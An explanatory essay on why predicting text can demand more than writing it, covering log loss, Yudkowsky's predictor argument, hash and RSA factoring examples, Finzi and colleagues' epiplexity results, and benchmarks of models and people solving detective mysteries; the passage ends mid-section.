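# Thought experiments in which predicting a text is harder than writing it

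## What predicting text asks for, and how to judge an example

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers train such models to predict enormous amounts of writing, mostly by people, including web pages, books, scientific papers and forum posts. A group of thought experiments is meant to show that this training does not necessarily limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote the text. Each describes a text that is easier to write than to predict, such as a detective story that names the culprit, a paper's abstract followed by its results, or a chess game with the result printed above the moves. To predict such a text well, a program would have to solve a problem that the author never solved, or solved with help that the program lacks.

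### Log loss and its floor

Models read and predict text in tokens, which are common words or fragments of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, the log loss, in bits:

loss = −log₂ p(next token | text so far)

Suppose a story has five suspects and the next word is the murderer's name. A reader with no idea gives each suspect one chance in five and has a loss of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, whoever did it. A reader who has worked the case out and puts 90% on the right name has a loss of 0.15 bits. The loss is higher, at 5.32 bits, for a reader who puts 90% on an innocent suspect and spreads the last 10% evenly over the other four. After each batch of text, gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters,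 in the direction that would have made the actual tokens more probable.

*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a medical example. A doctor's report describes a patient who became confused and began to shake on the third day in hospital, and it breaks off just before giving the level of ammonia in the blood. The model puts 70% on "elevated", 20% on "normal" and 10% on other words. The report continues with "normal", so the loss is 2.32 bits, the same as for the blind guess among five suspects. If the word had been "elevated", the loss would have been 0.51 bits. The adjustment that follows slightly strengthens whatever in the model favoured "normal".

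No predictor can bring the average loss to zero on text like this. Suppose that 70% of the reports that begin this way continue with "elevated" and 30% with "normal", and that nothing earlier on the page separates the two groups. The best possible forecast is 70/30, with an average loss of 0.88 bits. A 90/10 forecast averages 1.10 bits, because its loss is so high when the word is "normal". *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states the general result, which goes back to Claude Shannon in 1948. The average of log 1/P under the true probabilities, called the entropy, is a lower bound on the average length of any code for the messages, and log loss is a code length of this kind. The remaining 0.88 bits come from a fact that no amount of thought could extract from the context, here the state of the patient's blood. If the report had mentioned a liver test two paragraphs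 earlier, the minimum loss would be lower.

That floor assumes unlimited computing. Finzi and colleagues also use a time-bounded entropy, which is roughly the floor for a predictor with limited computing, and the two can differ greatly. Take a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a small secret number (the seed) into a long string of digits. A predictor with unlimited computing could try every seed, find the one that fits the digits so far, and then predict the rest almost perfectly. As far as anyone knows, the output of a strong generator looks like coin tosses to any predictor that runs in a practical amount of time, so that predictor's loss stays at about one bit per binary digit, however many digits it has seen.

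Predicting a text, then, requires whatever it would take to get from the best human's loss down to the floor. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2024) compared people and models on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. People did consistently worse than relatively small models, both at naming the likeliest next token and on perplexity, a measure computed from the average log loss. This didn't settle the dispute, because most observers still rated models below people at answering questions and writing code. Few people ever practise giving odds on the next word, so a fairer opponent is a specialist who has the same context, a library and ample time. A text requires depth, in the sense that matters here, only if no such specialist could get the loss down to the floor.

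### The belief, and Yudkowsky's reply

In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, disputed the common belief that next-token prediction can only match human performance and never surpass it. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it, and that there was "a pretty good chance" a good enough model could extrapolate from ordinary people to how someone with far greater insight would behave. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people.

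The reasoning behind the belief is better than it may look. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a short post about a hypothetical future model, sets it out before rejecting it. A model that only simulated the people who write on the internet would already predict the internet's text, so training would not push it further. Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it appears in no text, and predicting text doesn't require knowing it. In mid-2026, AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* still treated this as a common argument, and the newsletter's author admitted to having been confused about it for a long time.

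Silver and Sutton (2025) make a more moderate version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They grant that imitation reproduces many human skills competently but hold that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". They argue that existing human data cannot contain new theorems and scientific breakthroughs because these lie outside what people have understood.

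The reply that later writers mostly follow is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 8 April 2023), which distinguishes producing a text from predicting it. A generator (the writer, or whatever else produced the text) can put down anything plausible. Any sentence a person makes up is a human sentence. A predictor's loss, however, depends on the probability it gave to the words that actually came next. In the ammonia example, the doctor copies a figure from a laboratory sheet, but the predictor has to forecast that figure from the symptoms, which takes diagnosis the doctor never had to do. Yudkowsky concluded that being as intelligent as the generator is not guaranteed to be enough to predict it.

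This also shows the flaw in the argument for the belief. A simulated doctor without the laboratory sheet does not know what to write. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* describes humans as "just the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard". The process that produced the report includes the patient's liver and the laboratory's instruments as well as the doctor, and a predictor has to model all of it.

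Finzi and colleagues dispute a mathematical version of the belief. People often assume that a trained model can learn no structure that the data-generating process did not use, because the true process is a perfect model of itself and no other model can achieve a better expected score. Finzi and colleagues answer that a predictor with limited computing can learn such structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and over many steps stable shapes emerge that travel and collide. A predictor with unlimited computing can just run the rules. One without enough computing to do so predicts better if it learns the shapes and how they behave, although the rules mention none of them. The example shows that a predictor can learn more than the generator contains. It does not show that a predictor can learn more than people could, since people discovered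 the travelling shapes without using a neural network.

Yudkowsky wrote that predicting text is much harder than the task of the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator produces samples, and it succeeds when a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish them from real ones. If the samples are medical reports, the generator can describe an invented patient, as long as the report reads like a real one. It doesn't have to give a particular real patient's ammonia level correctly. This contrast holds when the generator produces the whole text. It weakens if the generator must continue a given text and the discriminator is expert enough to check the continuation against what came before, because the generator then also has to get the answer right and cannot hedge by spreading its probabilities.

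He went further and called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being an actual human. Readers who later reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected. One of them pointed out that being a human is not a task that stops at human level either, since more intelligent people do better at most of what people try to do. A narrower claim survives this objection and is enough to refute the belief as people usually state it: a model that has reached human ability can still lower its loss by becoming more able.

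### Four questions for an example

The general argument does not show that any particular text calls for superhuman ability. Four questions help to decide that.

1. Does the context determine the answer?
2. What work would find it?
3. Could memorization, breadth or error-averaging do that work instead?
4. Can a model learn it in steps?

A second page from the book's site, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, gives an example to test them on. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night without finding the law behind its motion. The page describes a hypothetical AI that has read only texts written up to 1601, has never heard of Brahe, and must predict each entry in his journal. The better it works out how planets move, including when Mars will appear to travel backwards, the lower its loss.

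In the Brahe example, the context nearly determines the answer. A long enough run of earlier positions determines the next one to within the accuracy of Brahe's instruments, leaving only the small uncertainties of that night's measurement error and whether the sky was clear. When the context determines much less, as in the ammonia example, a brilliant predictor may have almost the same loss as a competent one.

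Predicting the journal requires finding a rule that fits the record, which Johannes Kepler did using Brahe's own observations. This is more than the journal's writer could do, which refutes the idea that the writer's ability limits what prediction can require. But the example falls short of the standard of depth given above, because a specialist with the same pages and enough time found the rule. Examples of this sort are common in the debate, and it is easy to overstate what they prove.

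The next step is to rule out easier ways of reaching a low loss. The simplest is memorization. A model trained today has read Kepler's laws many times, which is why the AI's reading on the page stops at 1601. Another is breadth, which means doing many things that one specialist or another could do, though no one person could do them all. A model that equals the best cardiologist on hearts and the best tax lawyer on tax is more able than any single person, but it has done nothing that people cannot do. A third is error-averaging. If twelve observers had measured Mars every night, the mean of their readings would usually be more accurate than any one observer's, without any theory of planets. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on data from simulated experts and distinguishes three ways in which a model can outdo its sources. Its "skill denoising"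 corresponds to error-averaging and its "skill selection" to breadth. Its "skill generalization" comes closest to depth, though a generalization that is new to the sources may still be within a specialist's reach.

The question about steps matters because training proceeds by small improvements. A model predicting the position of Mars can lower its loss in stages. It can start by predicting that the planet will be where it was last night, then add last night's motion, then account for the backward loops that recur about every 26 months, and only after that refine the shape of the orbit. AGI Friday describes a similar progression for a disease that no doctor understands, in which the model first learns a crude association between "cough" and "fever" and later something like a theory of the illness. Pseudorandom digits don't allow gradual improvement, because a partly correct method of recovering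 the seed predicts no better than chance. Even when a model can improve in stages, it may not learn the underlying law. According to the same page about Brahe, models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

### Rewarded, learned, shown

People often confuse three claims. The first is that the loss rewards an ability, meaning that a model with the ability would predict better. The second is that a trained model has acquired the ability. The third is that the model shows the ability when someone uses the model.

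Yudkowsky's argument supports only the claim about reward. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* explicitly allows that a given design may be unable to learn what its loss favours. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) makes the related point that "next-token predictor" describes the task that shaped the model, and that treating it as a description of the finished model confuses two levels. Some critics hold that the loss reveals very little about what a model learns, which would leave the thought experiments true but not very informative. Separating the claim about reward from claims about what models learn also resolves much of the disagreement with Silver and Sutton. They are mostly predicting what imitation will deliver in practice, and they could be right about that even if the loss goes on rewarding ability far beyond the human level. They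 do disagree with Yudkowsky about what the data contain. They warn that an agent without its own contact with the world becomes an echo chamber of existing human knowledge, but Brahe's journal is human data too, and its observations were enough to work out the shape of Mars's orbit before any human knew it.

A model can also have an ability that its output doesn't show. A model that continues a beginner's homework predicts best by making the beginner's mistakes, however much it knows. How people sample from a model also affects how capable it looks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data, a result they call transcendence. They proved that low-temperature sampling, a setting that favours the model's most likely moves, can produce this effect. The setting doesn't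 change what the model has learned, so the same trained network can look weaker or stronger than the players in its data.

Evidence from current systems needs the same care because developers now add other kinds of training to next-token prediction, including reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. By 2024, one reviewer of Yudkowsky's post had already called the question about a purely predictive model academic. When a current model proves a new theorem, it plainly has an ability that those it learned from lacked, but we can't tell from the theorem alone whether that ability came from predicting human text.

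## A hash followed by its plaintext, and a product followed by its prime factors

Cryptography provides the clearest examples of text that is easy to write and hard to predict, and Yudkowsky used two of them. In one, a page shows a hash and then the text that someone scrambled to produce it. In the other, the page shows a large number and then the two primes that someone multiplied to get it. Both rely on a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse.

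### The hash and its plaintext

A hash function turns a plaintext of any length into a string of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, one of the most common, returns 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The same plaintext always gives the same hash, but changing one letter of the plaintext changes about half of the bits, with no visible pattern. SHA-256 does this by putting the text through 64 rounds of shifting, adding and combining bits, which takes a laptop about a millionth of a second. Nobody knows a much faster way to recover the plaintext from the hash than trying one plaintext after another until one matches. This is why websites store hashes of passwords. A site can check a password by hashing it, but a thief who steals the list can't simply read the passwords.

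Suppose a programmer types eight random lowercase letters, runs SHA-256 on them, and writes down the hash first and the letters second. This takes her a few seconds and no talent. A predictor that reads the page from the beginning gets to the end of the hash and has to give probabilities for the letters. There are 26⁸ possible strings, about 209 billion. If the predictor can get nothing out of the hash, the best it can do is to treat them all as equally likely, and its loss is

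log₂(26⁸) = 8 × 4.70 = 37.6 bits.

Yet the hash is enough to identify the string, because there are so many possible hashes (2²⁵⁶) that almost certainly no two of the 209 billion strings share one. A predictor that could invert SHA-256 would put nearly all its probability on the right string and have almost no loss. The programmer didn't have to invert anything, because she had the letters before the hash.

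Putting the letters first removes the difficulty. Every predictor loses 37.6 bits on them because they are random, but then only has to run SHA-256 on them to predict all 64 characters of the hash. The table gives the loss in bits on the whole page, first part plus second part, for a predictor that can compute the function but not invert it and for one with unlimited computing power.

| Order on the page | Limited computing | Unlimited computing |
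|---|---|---|
| Letters, then hash | 37.6 + 0 = 37.6 | 37.6 + 0 = 37.6 |
| Hash, then letters | 256 + 37.6 = 293.6 | 37.6 + 0 = 37.6 |

With unlimited computing, a predictor does equally well in either order. Only 209 billion hashes can occur, so it needs 37.6 bits to encode the hash and none for the letters that follow. To a predictor with limited computing, the hash looks like 256 coin tosses, so the text takes 256 more bits to encode when the hash comes before the letters than when it comes after them.

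Eight letters are too few for the example to show depth, at least if the opposing specialist may use a computer. A good graphics card computes SHA-256 roughly ten billion times a second, so it could try all 209 billion strings in under a minute. With twenty random letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings and the loss without inversion is 94 bits. The same card would need some 60 billion years to try them all, which puts this version out of reach for any specialist.

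A predictor with limited computing can still save a few bits. Once seven of the eight letters have appeared, a predictor that can run SHA-256 can hash the 26 remaining possible strings and find the one that matches, saving the last 4.7 bits. Predicting the last two letters takes 676 hashes, and predicting the last three takes 17,576, so each doubling of the work saves about one more bit. With a minute on the graphics card for each letter, it could work out the last eight letters of the twenty-letter string but would do little better on the first twelve.

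### Plaintexts that need no inversion

The example works only if the plaintext is hard to guess. The SHA-256 hash of "password" begins 5e884898, and the pair appears on many web pages because people compile tables of common passwords and their hashes. A model that has read the pair often enough can produce "password" after the hash from memory. Careful websites defeat such tables by adding random characters, called a salt, to each password before hashing it.

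Even if a predictor hasn't memorized a hash, it can find a guessable plaintext without inverting the hash function. If the context makes it clear that the plaintext is one of the thousand most common English words, a predictor that can run SHA-256 only has to hash those words and see which result matches. It may even predict the hash before it appears. If every example so far in a programming tutorial has used the phrase "hello world", a predictor can guess that the next hash will be the hash of that phrase.

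In principle such a bet pays off however unlikely the guess. Say that the predictor's best guess at the plaintext has probability q of being right. It can put probability q on the matching hash and spread the rest over all the others, which saves on average about

q × (256 − log₂(1/q)) bits

compared with treating the hash as coin tosses. For an even chance that comes to roughly 127 bits. For one chance in ten billion it comes to about 0.00000002 bits. The second saving is real, but training could hardly detect it, because the guess would come true about once in ten billion hashes. A model would do practically as well by learning that all sixteen characters are equally common. For the example to work as intended, then, the plaintext has to be long and random, like the twenty letters.

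### The product and its factors

Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is quick with a pencil. Factoring 8,633 into 89 and 97 takes longer, and the gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. The RSA cryptosystem, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman invented in 1977, uses this difference to protect messages and digital signatures. Anyone may know the product, but reading the messages requires the two primes. In 1991 their company published a list of such products as a factoring challenge.

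RSA-260, from that list, has 260 decimal digits and is the product of two 130-digit primes. There are somewhat under 10¹²⁷ possible primes for the smaller factor. A predictor that sees the product but cannot factor it therefore loses about 420 bits on the first prime, while one that can factor it loses almost nothing. Either predictor can then find the second prime by long division. If the text gives the primes before the product, a predictor only needs to multiply them.

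Here too a predictor can get part of the answer more easily. A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996 quickly recovers the first prime from the first half of its digits. A predictor that used it would need to guess only the first 65 or so digits and could then compute the other 65, but no one who cannot factor the product can reliably predict those first 65.

The public record for factoring has been broken twice in the past few months. It had stood for six years at RSA-250, an 829-bit number. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), a French and American team factored it using 2,700 years of processor-core time spread over tens of thousands of machines. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the work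 at about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth some $414,000. Later that month Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the factors of RSA-896, which is named for its length in bits rather than decimal digits. The computation ran for ten days on as many as 2,048 graphics processors, according to *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

AI systems contributed to both of the 2026 records. NDTV Profit's *Has AI Lab Cracked 2048-Bit RSA Encryption?* (2026) even credited Anthropic's model Claude with factoring RSA-896. Rzeczpospolita reported that Claude helped adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and Weis said that the algorithm itself was not significantly faster. This was useful engineering, but it falls far short of reading a product and assigning a high probability to the right prime.

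These records show that specialists with a data centre can factor a product of 896 bits. Current practice is to use RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits, and Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking one would take about ten billion times the effort of factoring RSA-260. No specialist could reach the floor for a product of that size with any known method.

Cook's blog post also contains a real instance of the example, in a footnote that gives RSA-260 in full and then its two primes. A model trained before September 2026 would have needed hundreds of bits to encode the first prime, but one trained on enough later copies of those digits can reproduce them. Readers can check the primes with just a division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* points out.

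The belief that factoring is infeasible at 2,048 bits is unproven. In November 2026 rumours spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had an algorithm for factoring in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number's length. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) traces the most prominent version to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He wrote on his blog that he had heard the rumour repeatedly, then struck out the comment and asked people not to cite it as confirmation. Neither company had announced such a result by the end of the month, and the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan described some of the online claims as exaggerated or incorrect, NDTV Profit reported. A polynomial-time algorithm might still be too slow for real keys. A fast one would undermine the factoring example but not the hash example, because SHA-256 does not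 rely on factoring.

### The formal version

Finzi and colleagues put the effect of order into a theorem, starting from the standard cryptographic definition of a one-way function. A program must be able to compute the function f in polynomial time. And every polynomial-time program A that tries to invert it must almost always fail:

Pr[A, given f(x), finds an input that f maps to f(x)] < 1/nᶜ for every constant c, once n is large enough.

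Here x is a uniformly random string of n bits. Like the twenty random letters, this randomness keeps a program from succeeding by guessing "password". No one has proved that any function meets this definition. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is a major open problem in computer science.

Next they separate what a predictor with limited time can learn about some data from what stays random to it. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, they choose the one with the smallest sum of its own length in bits and its average log loss on the data. That program's average log loss is the *time-bounded entropy* of the data, the part that stays random to a predictor with that much time. Its length is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure a predictor needs to predict well within the time limit.

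A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. Coin tosses have a lot of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, since the best program gives every outcome the same probability. Finzi and colleagues prove that the same holds for the output of a strong pseudorandom generator under polynomial time limits. They list hashes and randomly generated access keys among data with negligible learnable content. This limits what the hash example can show about training. A predictor with enough computing power could gain the 37.6 bits, but for one with realistic computing power they behave like noise, so it learns nothing from them.

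The theorem concerns one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that match every string of n bits with exactly one other string of n bits and leave none out. Let X be a random string and Y = f(X), and let H stand for time-bounded entropy with a polynomial time limit. Then

H(Y) + H(X | Y) > H(X) + H(Y | X) + c log n

for every constant c, once n is large enough. The left side is the loss on a page with the output first, like the hash followed by its plaintext. The right side is the loss when the input comes first.

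In the proof, X and Y are both uniformly random strings, so a predictor loses about n bits on whichever comes first. If X comes first, the predictor can compute Y with f, so it loses almost nothing on Y. When Y comes first, suppose a fast predictor gives the true X a probability p that averages φ. Drawing one guess at random from the predictor's probabilities would then invert f with probability φ. Since f is one-way, φ must be below 1/nᶜ. The average of log(1/p) is at least log(1/φ), so the predictor's average loss on X is more than c log n.

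This guarantees a much smaller gap than the hash example suggests. When n is 256, log₂ n is only 8, while the gap in the table above is 256 bits. The guarantee is weak because the definition rules out only programs that succeed more often than 1/nᶜ. Under the stronger assumption that every fast program's chance of success shrinks exponentially with n, the same proof gives a gap proportional to n.

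Bayes' theorem is enough to deduce the plaintext from the hash, given the definition of SHA-256 and the fact that all strings are equally likely, but the limited predictor lacks the time to carry out the deduction. Finzi and colleagues derive the corollary that if a fast model predicts well in the forward direction, its predictions in the two directions must contradict each other for at least some strings, by a factor that grows with n.

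### Two experiments with Rule 30

To see whether real networks behave this way, they used Rule 30, a procedure that updates a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right),

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Although the rule is this simple, its output soon looks random. In one test with a row of 64 cells and 48 updates, a language model trained to predict the last row from the first made no progress at all, even though this was the forward direction.

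In the experiment on order, Finzi and colleagues used only eight updates and joined the ends of the row to form a ring. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the final row from the starting row and the starting row from the final one. The model's loss reached the theoretical minimum in the forward direction but stayed above it in the backward direction, and the gap persisted as they made the row longer.

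They describe Rule 30 as believed to be one-way, while noting that it differs from the functions that cryptographers use. However, eight updates are not hard to invert. Anyone who knows the new row and two adjacent cells of the old row can use the formula to work out the old cell to their left, then the next one, and so on round the ring. There are only four ways to fill in the first two cells, so a short program can undo an update by trying each in one trip round the ring and discarding any whose ends don't match. Eight updates leave at most 4⁸ = 65,536 possible starting rows, however long the row is. The gap therefore cannot be an example of the theorem. The network failed at an inversion that an ordinary program could do, either because it did not learn the method in training or because it had too little computing per cell to carry it out. The result is therefore better evidence about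 what networks learn than about what is infeasible.

In the other experiment, the network did learn to work backwards. Finzi and colleagues generated random rows of 32 cells and updated each one four times. The network saw the starting row without its first h cells, for values of h from 0 to 5, and had to predict the final row one cell at a time. The visible cells give no information about the missing ones, so the best possible average loss is h bits. A predictor can reach that loss only by inferring the missing cells from each cell of the final row as it appears. It can then predict the rest of the row exactly.

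All the networks reached the minimum, so they had learned to infer the missing cells. The program that produced the data only applies the rule and deletes some cells, so this is a small example of a network learning to do something its data source never did. The estimated epiplexity grew with the number of hidden cells.

The computing needed for training, however, grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues think the network runs all 2ʰ possible starting rows through the rule and drops those that conflict with the cells seen so far, which would explain the growth. They infer this from how the loss fell during training. Hiding five cells leaves only 32 possibilities. If the computing kept doubling with each bit, the 37.6 bits of the eight-letter string would take more than six billion times as much as those five. Prediction doesn't always require this growth, since some missing information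 takes much less computing to infer, as it did in the same paper's test with Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before.

### A superhuman demand with almost no partial credit

The hash of a long random string does as well as any text could on the first three of the four questions for judging an example. The hash determines the plaintext, but the only known way to find it is a search that no person, team or data centre could finish. Memorization doesn't help, because the string has never appeared before, and breadth doesn't help, because no specialist in any field knows how to invert SHA-256. Averaging out errors doesn't help either, because wrong guesses at a random string don't cluster around the right one. Predicting the plaintext is therefore superhuman in the strictest sense, and it is also beyond any machine that people know how to build.

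The hash example offers almost no gradual improvement for gradient descent to follow. A model that has learned most of SHA-256 gains nothing from it if one wrong bit early in the calculation scrambles the result. Once the model can run the function perfectly, each further bit takes twice as much work as the one before. The factoring example is only slightly easier to learn in steps. A model can improve gradually on the second prime by first estimating the leading digits and later learning to divide exactly, but this takes only school arithmetic. Predicting the first prime is the superhuman part, and no comparable path is known for it. Yudkowsky himself took it as obvious that GPT models would not succeed with primes of any significant size.

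## A detective story that names the culprit

Readers of detective fiction often work out who the murderer is before the last chapter, whereas nobody can work out a long random string from its hash. Ilya Sutskever used detective fiction as an example in a 2019 talk about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. He argued that when a murder mystery is about to reveal the criminal's name, a model able to predict it must have worked out from the evidence who did it. He gave a longer version in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. In this version, the detective has gathered the suspects and is about to name the murderer. *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?* transcribes the passage in which he said that predicting the next word takes "a fair amount of reasoning" about the characters and their intentions.

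### From culprit to clues and back

An author can choose the culprit before she starts writing. Suppose she decides that the gardener poisoned his employer. She gives him a motive, mentions a missing tin of weedkiller in chapter three, and makes a nephew with gambling debts look guilty. She invents each of these details already knowing the culprit. The reader has to infer the culprit from the clues. Finzi and colleagues point out that the author need never have made that inference.

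*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to write 25-paragraph mysteries. Until the last paragraph, every request names the culprit and an innocent character who should look guilty, and instructs the model not to give either away yet. If the same model later read the story without those instructions, it would have to infer from the first 24 paragraphs the name it was given as the author.

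Writing a good mystery is still hard. The same instructions call for a "fair play" story, which contains all the information needed to solve it but misleads a naive reader. An author has to imagine how readers will reason and check that the clues don't fit another character equally well. But she already knows the answer, and checking a solution is usually easier than finding one.

A reader can find the culprit by asking how likely the clues would be if each suspect in turn were guilty:

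P(suspect | clues) ∝ P(suspect) × P(clues | suspect)

With five equally likely suspects and no clues, the loss on the culprit's name is 2.32 bits. Suppose the missing weedkiller is eight times as likely to appear in a story where the gardener did it as in one where anyone else did. His probability then rises from 1/5 to 8/12, or 67%, and the loss on his name falls to 0.58 bits. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises his probability to 64/68, or 94%, and lowers the loss to 0.09 bits. A model that uses only one of the two clues predicts better than one that uses neither, so a model can improve one clue at a time.

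Clues in real detective stories are harder to interpret. An alibi in chapter ten can change the meaning of something in chapter three, and some clues are meant to incriminate the wrong person. A reader who is misled into giving the wrong suspect a high probability does worse than one who gives every suspect an equal probability.

Solving the case also reduces a model's total loss only slightly. If the model's loss averages three bits per word on an 80,000-word novel, its total loss is 240,000 bits, and the murderer's name accounts for about one part in 100,000 of that. Knowing the culprit also helps predict other passages, such as the detective's explanation, but most of the novel's words have little to do with who did it.

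### A network that infers what the generator knew

In an experiment that Finzi and colleagues ran with Markov chains, the missing information affects far more of the text.

1. A program makes a random table for eight symbols, say A to H. The table has one list of probabilities per symbol, and the list for C gives the chance of each symbol coming straight after C.
2. The program uses the full table to write a sequence of 512 symbols. At each step it finds the list for the current symbol and draws the next symbol from it.
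3. It deletes some of the eight lists from the table.
4. A transformer reads what is left of the table and then predicts the sequence, one symbol at a time.

If the list for C is still there, the network only has to look it up. If the list is missing, the network has to use what followed C earlier in the sequence. Suppose C has appeared 20 times and D followed it 12 times. The plain estimate for D is 12/20, or 60%. If all possible lists were equally likely at the start, the best estimate adds one to the count for each of the eight symbols, which gives (12 + 1)/(20 + 8), or 46%. Each symbol appears about 64 times in an average sequence, so these estimates improve a good deal by the end.

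When only some lists were missing, the network's final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that uses both methods. At first, the network looked up the lists it could see and, for the other symbols, relied on how common each symbol was overall. Later in training, it learned to estimate the missing lists from the sequence. Memorization couldn't have produced this result, because the table was random.

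The program that wrote the sequences had the whole table, so it never estimated anything. It started with the hidden fact and produced the evidence, as a mystery writer does. The network learned an inference that appears nowhere in the program. Finzi and colleagues also estimated the epiplexity, the amount of structure the network learned, and found that it was higher when some of the lists were missing than when all or none were.

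This inference is much easier than inverting a hash, where a nearly correct guess is no help. A missing list contains seven independent probabilities, but the network doesn't have to search through possible lists, because every C in the sequence improves its estimate a little.

As with the Markov chain, the evidence in a detective story builds up as the text goes on. The search is even easier, because there are only five suspects. But judging how well a few hundred pages of evidence fit each suspect is hard, and no simple count can do it. The Markov chain experiment shows that a network can learn to infer information its data source already had, but that inference relies on counting what follows each letter, which is easy for people and a different skill from solving a murder.

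### Models and people on the same mysteries

There are direct tests of that skill. *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) collected 191 puzzles from the website 5 Minute Mystery. The puzzles average about 1,200 words, and in nearly all of them the reader has to choose the guilty person from four or five options. About 2,000 people had tried each puzzle, and the website counted only their first attempts. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 of the puzzles to eight newer language models and to Jev, a commercial system that picks an option without writing any text.

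| Who chose the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24% |
| GPT-4, answering at once | 27% |
| Jev (50 puzzles) | 36% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step first | 38% |
| Average human visitor | 47% |
| Best language model in the 2026 test (50 puzzles) | 73% |
| GPT-4, given the author's explanation | 83% |
| Ten best human solvers | 80–90% |

GPT-4 did barely better than chance when it had to answer at once. This condition is closest to Sutskever's example, because a model reading a novel has to give a probability for the culprit's name without first writing notes. Any reward in training for solving mysteries had not taught GPT-4 to solve these in one go. Letting it reason in writing raised its score to 38%, still below the average visitor's.

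By 2026 the best model was well above that average. With only 50 puzzles, the margin of error on 73% is about 12 percentage points, so it's unclear whether the model is worse than the ten best people or about as good. No one could expect a perfect score either, because GPT-4 still chose a different answer in 17% of cases after reading the author's explanation, and Del and Fishel accept that some puzzles may be ill-defined.

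*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) makes a more careful comparison, using an adapted version of the detective board game of that name. A player reads an introduction to a case and a few questions about it, then visits about 15 locations in any order and collects a short text at each. The player answers the questions again after every visit. Five computer science students at University College London and 22 models worked through the same 11 cases, which had 37 questions in total. The researchers paid the students by the hour and doubled the pay of the best scorer on each case.

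Each answer received between 0 and 3 points, and the overall score gave equal weight to the final answers and the average across all stages of the case. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 2.14 and GPT-5 scored 2.10, while the best student scored 1.80 and the average student scored 1.43. Leelawat and Griffin place GPT-5 at about the 98th percentile of people, but their 95% interval runs from the 86th to the 100th because there were so few students and questions.

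Averaged across all stages, GPT-5 scored 1.79 and the best student 1.29. On the final answers, GPT-5 scored 2.41 and the best student 2.30, a gap too small to mean much. The final answers are the fairer comparison for Sutskever's example, because his detective names the murderer after all the clues have been given. The students weren't specialists, and those who took longer over the cases tended to do better, so an experienced solver with ample time might well have beaten all five.

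There are two other reasons to be cautious about the models' lead. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grading against human markers using sample answers that the researchers had written, so the check could not have revealed a bias towards the way models phrase their answers. The models also did worse relative to people on the longer cases, and the longest had only about 4,000 words, a small fraction of the length of a novel.

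The top scorers were reasoning models, which are further trained to work through a problem before they answer. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 1.45, about as high as the average student. High scores on mysteries are therefore weak evidence about what models learn from next-token prediction alone.

### Ways to name the culprit without solving the case

A model might name the culprit correctly because it already knows the plot. The puzzles in *True Detective* had been on a public website for years, so some of the 73% in 2026 could come from memory. The problem is worse for famous novels. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) asked models to identify the culprit in out-of-copyright mysteries, and changed the characters' names to make recall harder. According to Leelawat and Griffin, GPT-4o was right in 84% of the stories, and its accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points when the names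 or theme changed. They take the drop as a sign that the originals were in the model's training data.

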